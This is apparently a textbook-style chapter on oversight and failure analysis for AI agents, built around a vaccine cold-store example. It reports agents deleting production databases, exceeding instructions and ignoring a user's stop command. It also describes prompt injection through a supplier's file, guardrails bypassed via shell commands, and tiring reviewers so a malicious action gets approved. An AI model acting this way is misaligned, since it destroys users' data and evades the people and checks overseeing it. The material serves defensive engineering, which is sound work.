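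The researchers assigned the causes in all 290 reports to the model, the harness and the user. A report can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Source of the cause | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), malicious instructions in outside text (21) |
| Harness | 218 (75%) | Guardrails that failed (147), rules too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
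| User | 105 (36%) | Automatic approval of every action (80), approval requests that did not show the effect (31) |

The harness's share is large partly because of how the study counts, since almost any accident involves a safeguard that failed to prevent it. The proportions also cover only accidents that people chose to report. Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without damage, so the study cannot show how often agents destroy files.

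Its details of how guardrails fail are more useful. In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, a program that runs typed commands. An agent that couldn't open a file with the harness's reading tool could still print it with the shell command `cat`. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports, often because many commands can have the same effect. For example, a filter that blocks the delete command `rm` does not stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

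Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that applies its rules to the files themselves. If the user has denied access to a password file, every command that tries to read it fails. YoloFS also holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, much as Cordon does. But a leaked password cannot be taken back, so YoloFS has to check access before a command reads the file.

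### When model text runs as code

In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. In another report, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe a whole drive. In both cases, the receiving program interpreted text that was supposed to be a name as an instruction.

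Databases have the same weakness if a program builds its queries by joining strings. Suppose the code behind `quarantine_batch` inserts the model's two arguments into a command in SQL, the language of most databases:

```python
query = ("UPDATE batches SET status = 'quarantined', reason = '"
         + reason + "' WHERE batch_id = '" + batch_id + "'")
```

With the reason "above 8 °C", this works. Now suppose the model copies its reason from a maintenance note with a stray apostrophe: `door left open by drivers' -- see log`. The database receives this:

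```sql
UPDATE batches SET status = 'quarantined', reason = 'door left open by drivers' -- see log' WHERE batch_id = 'B-1047'
```

The apostrophe ends the reason early, and in SQL two hyphens begin a comment, which the database ignores. The condition that limited the change to B-1047 is now part of that comment, so the database quarantines every batch in the cold store and reports success. The schema check would not have helped, because the batch number was correct and a reason may contain any text. Here the cause was a typing error, but an attacker could write such a note on purpose, an attack known as SQL injection.

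A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the values separately:

```python
database.execute(
    "UPDATE batches SET status = 'quarantined', reason = ? WHERE batch_id = ?",
    (reason, batch_id))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The structure of the command is fixed before the values go in, so the database stores the whole note as a reason, including the stray apostrophe, and changes only B-1047. A harness can protect file deletions in a similar way by passing the file name directly to the program that deletes files, without using a shell, so that "~" is treated as an ordinary name.

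Parameterised queries do not correct a wrong value, so a request for B-1046 would still quarantine the wrong batch. They also do not help when the model writes the whole query, as in some data-analysis agents. In that case, the credential has to limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it read certain tables without changing any.

Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model processes its instructions and any outside text as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore influence the model in the same way as a sentence from the operator. Developers can lower the risk by marking outside text as data and training models to give it less weight. But David C warns that there may never be a complete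 fix, and that filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can always reword them.

It recommends limiting what the model can do after reading such text. One simple rule is that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. The supplier may tell the cold store when a delivery will arrive but may not release a batch, so an agent that has read the supplier's email should not be allowed to release one either. Applied strictly, the rule would leave an agent that reads many sources with almost no permissions. A cold store could avoid this by giving the email to a separate agent that can only fill in a delivery date, then passing that date to the agent that manages batches.

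The same limit also contains ordinary mistakes, which were a far more common cause than malicious instructions in the 290 reports.

### What each defence would have stopped

The public accounts are detailed enough to estimate what five common defences would have done in the two incidents. For Cost Explorer, the table assumes that the Financial Times' sources are right about the deletion:

| Defence | PocketOS | Cost Explorer |
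|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived token | Prevents the deletion if the token permits only domain changes, or has expired | A narrower role prevents it, but a shorter-lived one may not, since the engineers were using it at the time |
| Separate environments | Prevents it if nothing within the staging agent's reach works in production | Little effect if the engineers meant the agent to work in production |
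| Delayed deletion | Makes it reversible for 48 hours | Might shorten the interruption |
| Off-site backups | Restored the data, two days later | Would restore data, but the environment would still need rebuilding |
| Peer review | Only if Railway's API required it | Prevents it if the reviewer spots the problem |

A narrow scope is the only one of these defences that would probably have prevented both incidents, and it does not depend on anyone noticing the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate (May 2026) and its international partners similarly advised organisations to enforce strict privilege controls on agents and limit them to low-risk tasks. But it is hard to know in advance what an agent will need. Zhong and colleagues found that overly strict rules led users to switch protection off. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent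 later deleted 90% of the project.

Short lifetimes address the separate problem of forgotten tokens. The token at PocketOS was long-lived and stored on a developer's machine. If it had expired an hour after Crane last changed a domain, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. Railway's MCP server now issues short-lived tokens and keeps none on disk, although an agent could still misuse one before it expires.

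PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that worked everywhere. Replit, which sells a coding agent, had a similar failure in July 2025, when its agent deleted a customer's production data while working in development. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically, so users no longer had to do it themselves. This separation is still needed with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

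Delayed deletion is easy to implement and doesn't require predicting what the agent will do, but it protects only against deletion. Overwriting was more common in the 290 reports, and if an agent replaces a file with an empty one, the delay doesn't preserve the original unless the system also keeps old versions. Off-site backups protect against both, provided that the agent's credential cannot delete them, but neither measure can reverse a leak.

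Peer review suits planned changes, such as the work on Cost Explorer. At PocketOS, the agent went straight from an error message to a command, so colleagues had no proposal to review. A review rule in the company's handbook would not have stopped the command, because Railway's API accepted such requests from anyone with the token.

The cold store should start with a narrow credential, then add a delay to any deletion that a pharmacist's credential still permits. The delay's length should depend on how soon somebody would notice the deletion. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon and its customers noticed on Saturday morning, before a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A cold store that closes for the weekend might not discover a missing batch record until Monday, when the same delay would already have ended.

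## Operator interfaces: approvals, alarms and takeovers

A narrow credential limits the harm an agent can do, but many systems also rely on a person to stop its mistakes. The cold store gives its operator three different jobs:

| Job | Cold-store example | What starts it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a proposed action | Allowing or refusing an order for 400 doses | A request from the agent | The operator approves a wrong order |
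| Responding to an alarm | Finding out why a bay is above 8 °C | A warning from a detector | The operator ignores a true alarm, or no alarm sounds |
| Taking over control | Sorting 40 batches by hand after the agent stops | A breakdown, or the operator's own decision | The operator acts too late, or doesn't know what the agent has already done |

An operator can often read the evidence before approving an action, but alarms and takeovers allow less time because the problem may be getting worse. A refrigerated shelf that has triggered an alarm, for example, keeps warming while the operator reads.

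### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the operator might approve a replacement for batch B-1047 although a second sensor on her screen shows a normal temperature. Automation bias also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the shelf sensor sticks at 5.0 °C, the system raises no alarm, so nothing prompts the operator to check.

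In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore get the hardest cases while losing the routine practice that kept them skilled. Bainbridge added that even motivated people cannot stay alert for long when watching for faults that almost never occur. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in operator training.

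Suppose the cold store's pharmacist used to judge 20 batches a week and now judges only the two a month that the model finds ambiguous. She no longer sees easy cases to compare them with. If the cold store set its deferral thresholds using her old error rate, it may now be sending her cases that she would get wrong.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped using such prompts by default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In the new default, "auto mode", a classifier built on an AI model checks tool calls and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

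Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic believes many users approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe.

In a more direct test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a prepared environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, but allowed six that testers had refused.

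Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify the change. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read least.

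Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing.

The automatic check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found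 a higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice works only if they read the request more carefully than most of the testers did.

Survey responses suggest that many developers don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 107 software practitioners on how they handle these requests, allowing more than one answer. It found that 47.7% reported reading them carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse. But 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, so low average attention doesn't necessarily mean low attention to every request.

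Some users avoid prompts altogether by switching off permission checks. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started this way, and the practice also contributed to many of the accidents Zhong and colleagues collected. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents because often their only alternative to frequent prompts is an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

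### What the approval screen shows

Operators may make poor decisions because they lack information, as well as because they are inattentive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command to order 400 doses, for example, does not show why the agent is placing the order or whether it can be cancelled.

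An approval prompt that covers a single step can also hide a problem that developed over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

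Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
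| The user's original instruction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the original instruction at the top and a summary of the consequence directly above the buttons. In the example, the summary was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The summary linked to the relevant steps, but the reviewer had to judge whether the action broke the instruction.

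Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the effect of organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly as the screens became more detailed, so reviewers may have become more cautious in general.

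The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers were probably more alert than an operator who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

For B-1047, a screen organised around consequences might read: "This order buys 400 doses to replace B-1047. The evidence of spoilage comes from one sensor, which reads 4 °C higher than the one beside it. The supplier allows free cancellation until 06:00." Software should take these facts from the sensor records and the supplier's terms rather than from a summary by the model, which could repeat its mistake.

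An approval must apply only to the exact action the operator saw on the screen. If the agent changes the quantity from 400 to 4,000 after the operator clicks, the harness should discard the approval and ask again.

Software can stop some unsafe actions without human approval. Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind their screen to block actions automatically in simulated attacks on two small models. For one model, runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest letting the monitor handle clear cases and sending those with missing evidence to a person.

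### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users set rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages.

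One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

The group with rules blocked 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, while the group that decided on every action blocked 59.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The design with rules also blocked a smaller share than the design with an AI reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

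Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. The later recruitment does not explain the result, because the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was 25.0 points among the 94 people assigned at random. However, only 16 of those 94 people had rules.

The rules gave little protection because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide when prompted. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. The groups did not see the same mix of prompts, and the study cannot show why people with rules approved more. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

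Every access to private data in the simulation went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, though they could not know in advance which requests would come.

A cold store can make some of these decisions for its operators. For example, its narrow credential prevents the release of a quarantined batch, whereas an "ask" rule would let a tired operator approve the release.

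### Limited reviewer attention

Adding prompts can make a system less safe if each one reduces the attention left for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this effect. A reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the probability of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. At review number *ℓ*, it is

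*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability 0.6 at the 45th review and 0.2 from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge, which an AI had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy sent only the riskiest 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let through 39%, while the best policy sent the riskiest 72% and let through 22%.

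An attacker could tire a reviewer with many harmless actions before submitting a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% kept the reviewer alert enough to stop the attack at that point, but the attack began to work after about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan did not test people. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But the testers caught only about 17% early on, whereas Turan assumes a fresh reviewer catches everything. Reviewers like those testers would need better information about each action as well as fewer prompts.

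Deciding which actions deserve the reviewer's limited attention is also hard. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, and the labels agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe.

### Alarms that are usually false

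Suppose the cold store checks 1,000 batches, of which 20 have spoiled. Its detector raises an alarm for 90% of spoiled batches (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of sound ones (its specificity). It therefore raises 0.9 × 20 = 18 true alarms and 0.1 × 980 = 98 false ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 15.5%, are true, and the detector misses two spoiled batches.

In general, if a share *π* of batches has spoiled and the detector has sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the share of alarms that are true is

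*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *t*)).

When spoilage is rare, specificity has the greater effect on this share:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity 90% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Sensitivity raised to 99% | 19.8 | 98 | 16.8% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 18 | 9.8 | 64.7% |
| Original detector, with a second independent check of every alarm | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62.3% |

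A second check as accurate as the first removes most false alarms but raises the expected number of missed batches from 2 to 3.8. The calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently, so it does not hold if both use the same sensor.

Even the original alarms are worth answering. If a pharmacist's review costs $300 and releasing a spoiled batch costs $100,000, as assumed earlier, reviewing all 116 alarms would cost $34,800 and could prevent losses of up to $1.8 million. But 84.5% of the alarms are false, so an operator may learn from experience to assume that they all are.

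In laboratory tests, the share of alarms people respond to often roughly matches the share that are true. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found this pattern in about 90% of participants. An operator in the cold store who did this and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones would answer about 18 of the 116 alarms and find about three spoiled batches.

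*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians working in hospitals overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are correct, for example when the doctor already knows about a drug interaction and is monitoring the patient, so these rates do not measure how often alert fatigue causes harm.

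Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so differences between visits may explain some of the decline, but it suggests that removing repeats is a sensible first step.

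In the cold store, one failed compressor could trigger 40 batch alarms at once. The software should combine them into a single alarm that names the bay and lists the affected batches. If nobody responds within ten minutes, it should call a second person. It also needs a separate alarm for data that is missing or has stopped updating, because the operator may otherwise assume that silence means all is well.

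### Taking over control

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

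| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | It changed the classification several times and discarded her earlier path when it did |
| 1.2 s | It recognised the danger of a collision but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering |

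Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The system did not warn the operator during that second. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with relying on a machine. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

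The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The alarm gave her almost no time, so the design depended on her continuous attention. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people cannot sustain this. The timing of warnings is also at issue in the US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control, even without an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when they felt ready. Participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. A design based on the average would give the slowest drivers too little time.

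Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the takeover request used sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment responded faster.

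A driver can take the wheel before understanding the surrounding traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the cars. Their position estimates stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants watched videos on a screen, so the times may differ on a road. Still, a driver who regains control within three seconds could misjudge how fast another car is approaching.

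A cold store warms slowly, but an operator who is at home may still respond too late. Suppose the compressor in a vaccine store fails at 04:00, when the shelf is at 5 °C. The shelf warms by 3 °C an hour, so it reaches the 8 °C limit at 05:00. The operator needs 50 minutes: 5 to notice the alarm, 25 to arrive and 20 to work out what has happened and move the vaccines. An alarm at 6 °C would sound at 04:20, so she would finish at 05:10, ten minutes too late. An alarm for the compressor failure would let her finish at 04:50, but it might also go off for brief faults that never warm the shelf.

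Taking over from a software agent is also difficult because the person inherits unfinished work. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, the agent may have taken many steps that the user never saw. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of 115 practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

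In the cold store, the handover screen should therefore use the database records and the harness log to list what the agent has completed, what it has started but not confirmed, and which decisions are still open. Otherwise, the operator might place an order by hand while the agent's order is still in the supplier's queue.

The operator also needs a way to stop the agent even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A stop button should disable the agent's credential and make the harness refuse further tool calls. The button cannot recall requests that other systems have already received, so the screen should list them.

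### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

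- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, no limit on the number of prompts and no maximum takeover time. A provider could install an approval screen and a stop button without knowing whether operators use them well. Oversight would be hard to describe as effective if reviewers caught only one dangerous action in seven, as Anthropic's testers did.

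These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, National Law Review reports. It moved the start date for systems in listed areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, Article 14 applies from August 2, 2028. Vaccine storage is not a listed area, so the cold store's system may fall outside both groups.

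Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

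## Mapping the boundaries of a system

The design of the cold-store system shows eight integration points between the shelf that holds batch B-1047 and the supplier of its replacement:

1. The sensor sends readings to the data service.
2. The data service passes six hours of readings to the model.
3. The quarantine rule reads the model's confidence score.
4. The harness parses the model's tool call.
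5. The warehouse database receives the quarantine request.
6. The operator's screen shows the judgement and the proposed order.
7. The harness receives the operator's approval.
8. The supplier's system receives the order.

A working system often has more, because people add scripts, accounts and tools after they finish the design.

### Finding every integration point

An engineer can start with one real batch and follow its data through the logs, from the sensor to the delivery van. The engineer can then trace backwards from each outside effect, such as a loaded van, a payment or an email, to look for inputs the forward trace missed. In the cold store, tracing back from the loaders' list might reveal a stock-planning program that copies its own version of every batch's status into the warehouse database at 06:00.

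Logs show only the routes that data has already taken. To find the others, the engineer should list every password and token that the agent can reach, what each one permits and when it expires. The PocketOS deletion showed that the search has to cover every file the agent can read, not only those for its task.

The engineer should also request the current list of tools from every MCP server and save it with the version numbers. General-purpose tools need particular attention, since one called `update_record` might be able to release a batch. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, recommends an approved list of tools and versions, and a registry of agents that operators regularly compare with the agents actually running. Neither the approved list nor the registry is complete if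 an agent can use a shell.

Finally, the engineer should look for other routes to the same operation, starting from the system that carries it out. For example, a review of Railway's dashboard alone would have missed that deletions through its API took effect immediately. In the cold store, the warehouse database's permissions might show that a pharmacist, an administrator and the 06:00 import can all release a quarantined batch. Some boundaries don't appear in any software, such as when the night guard reads out a temperature over the phone, so the engineer also has to talk to the staff.

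### A record for each boundary

Each integration point then gets a record of what its users may rely on and who is responsible for it. Here are three for the cold store:

| Field | Data service to model | Harness to warehouse database | Harness to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses | 360 readings, each with a time and a sensor code | A batch number and a reason | A vaccine, a quantity and an idempotency key |
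| Units | °C | None | Doses, though the supplier counts boxes of ten |
| Freshness | Newest reading at most 2 minutes old | Loaders' list at most 10 minutes old | Order list up to 2 minutes behind |
| Possible errors | Timeout, missing readings, stuck value, old copy | Timeout, unknown batch, wrong batch | Timeout with unknown outcome, wrong quantity, double delivery |
| Safe to repeat? | Yes | Yes | Only with the original key |
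| Reversible? | Nothing to reverse | Yes, until the vans leave at 07:00 | Free cancellation until 06:00 |
| Who notices a silent failure? | Nobody | A loader who checks batches with a thermometer | The clerk who receives the delivery |
| Owner | Refrigeration engineer | Warehouse manager | Purchasing manager |

The row on silent failures shows where the cold store needs new checks. "Nobody" in the first column means a stuck sensor could go unnoticed until a patient receives a spoiled vaccine. The clerk in the last column would notice a duplicate order, but only after the deadline for free cancellation.

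### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and works out how each part could fail. The method is much older than AI agents. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US Department of Defense procedure from 1980, as well as a 2025 version for machine-learning pipelines. For the cold store, a team could proceed as follows:

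1. List the parts, here the integration points.
2. For each part, list its failure modes, which are the specific ways it can fail.
3. Follow the effect of each failure to the end of the chain, such as a patient or a bill.
4. Identify the causes and any checks that already exist.
5. Score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect.
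6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Reduce the largest risks, then score them again.

With invented scores, four rows might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor sticks at 5.0 °C | Patients receive spoiled vaccine | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| The data service returns 100 of 360 readings | Patients receive spoiled vaccine | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
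| The quarantine request times out | The batch stays available until a retry succeeds | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| A retry places a second order | The cold store pays for 400 unneeded doses | 4 | 5 | 8 | 160 |

A program that counts the readings could lower the detection score in the second row from 6 to 1, which would cut the product from 180 to 30.

The stuck sensor and the duplicate order both score 160, although one can harm patients and the other only wastes money. This illustrates the main objection to multiplying the scores, which is that they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is two and a half times as bad. If the team had labelled its worst category 20 instead of 10, the order of the categories would be the same, but the stuck sensor would score 320 and rank far above the duplicate order. Small differences between products also mean little,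 because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur.

The product is still useful for a quick first sort, and it makes a team consider detection as well as damage. But ranking by severity first is a safer way to set priorities. Where the cold store has real failure rates and costs, it should use those instead, as in the earlier calculation of when to discard a batch.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by linking each failure mode to its typical causes, an observable signal and a control. Its examples for tools and interfaces include timeouts, inconsistent behaviour and changed schemas. The paper also covers unclear escalation paths and automation bias, which affect whether anyone catches a technical failure. The signal column is particularly useful for silent failures, because it stays empty until the team adds a check.

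### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses a system must prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), Nancy Leveson developed the method in 2012 and refined it with Thomas in 2018. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of component failures.

A controller is a person or program that issues commands, which STPA calls control actions. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the process it controls. In the cold store, the agent is a controller, the quarantine command is a control action, and the temperatures and batch statuses are feedback about the stock. The pharmacist is also a controller because she can release a batch. The 06:00 import is a controller too, although its designers never meant it to be one.

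The analysis has five steps. The team defines the losses and the hazards that lead to them, draws the controllers with their control actions and feedback, and identifies how each control action could be unsafe. It then works out why that might happen and writes constraints to prevent it.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies to a medical robot. For the quarantine command, they are:

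| How the command is unsafe | Cold-store example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | B-1047 has spoiled but stays "available" | The readings stop at 23:40, before the shelf warmed |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | A clinic goes without a sound batch | A new sensor reports Fahrenheit |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The quarantine takes effect at 07:05, after the vans have left | The case waited in the pharmacist's queue |
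| It stops too soon or lasts too long | B-1047 becomes "available" again at 06:00 | The import restores yesterday's status |

In the last row, no component failed. The agent quarantined the right batch, the database stored the change, and the import copied the statuses as its designers specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur in an AI system even if every component in the control loop works properly. The cold store could prevent this loss with a constraint that only a pharmacist's account may release a quarantined batch, so the database would reject the import's change.

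### What each method finds

A team using FMEA would probably find the stuck sensor, because the sensor is a part and sticking is one way it can fail. The team could easily miss the import, which has no fault of its own. STPA is more likely to find the import, but it is a worst-case analysis, so it doesn't estimate how often the problem will occur. A team with little time could therefore use FMEA for all the cold store's boundaries and STPA for the few commands that can harm patients.

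Engineers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). ASD's ACSC and its partners now recommend STPA by name for AI agents, on the grounds that security risks often come from interactions between components.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Each tool works correctly, and the harm comes from combining them.

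The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values and how the agent could cause a corresponding loss. From this they derived two rules. An email must not include details that should be kept from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee immediately after it changes an event. Software outside the agent would enforce such rules by blocking some sequences of calls, requiring others, allowing safe ones and asking the user about the rest. A similar rule in the cold store could require a read-back after every quarantine.

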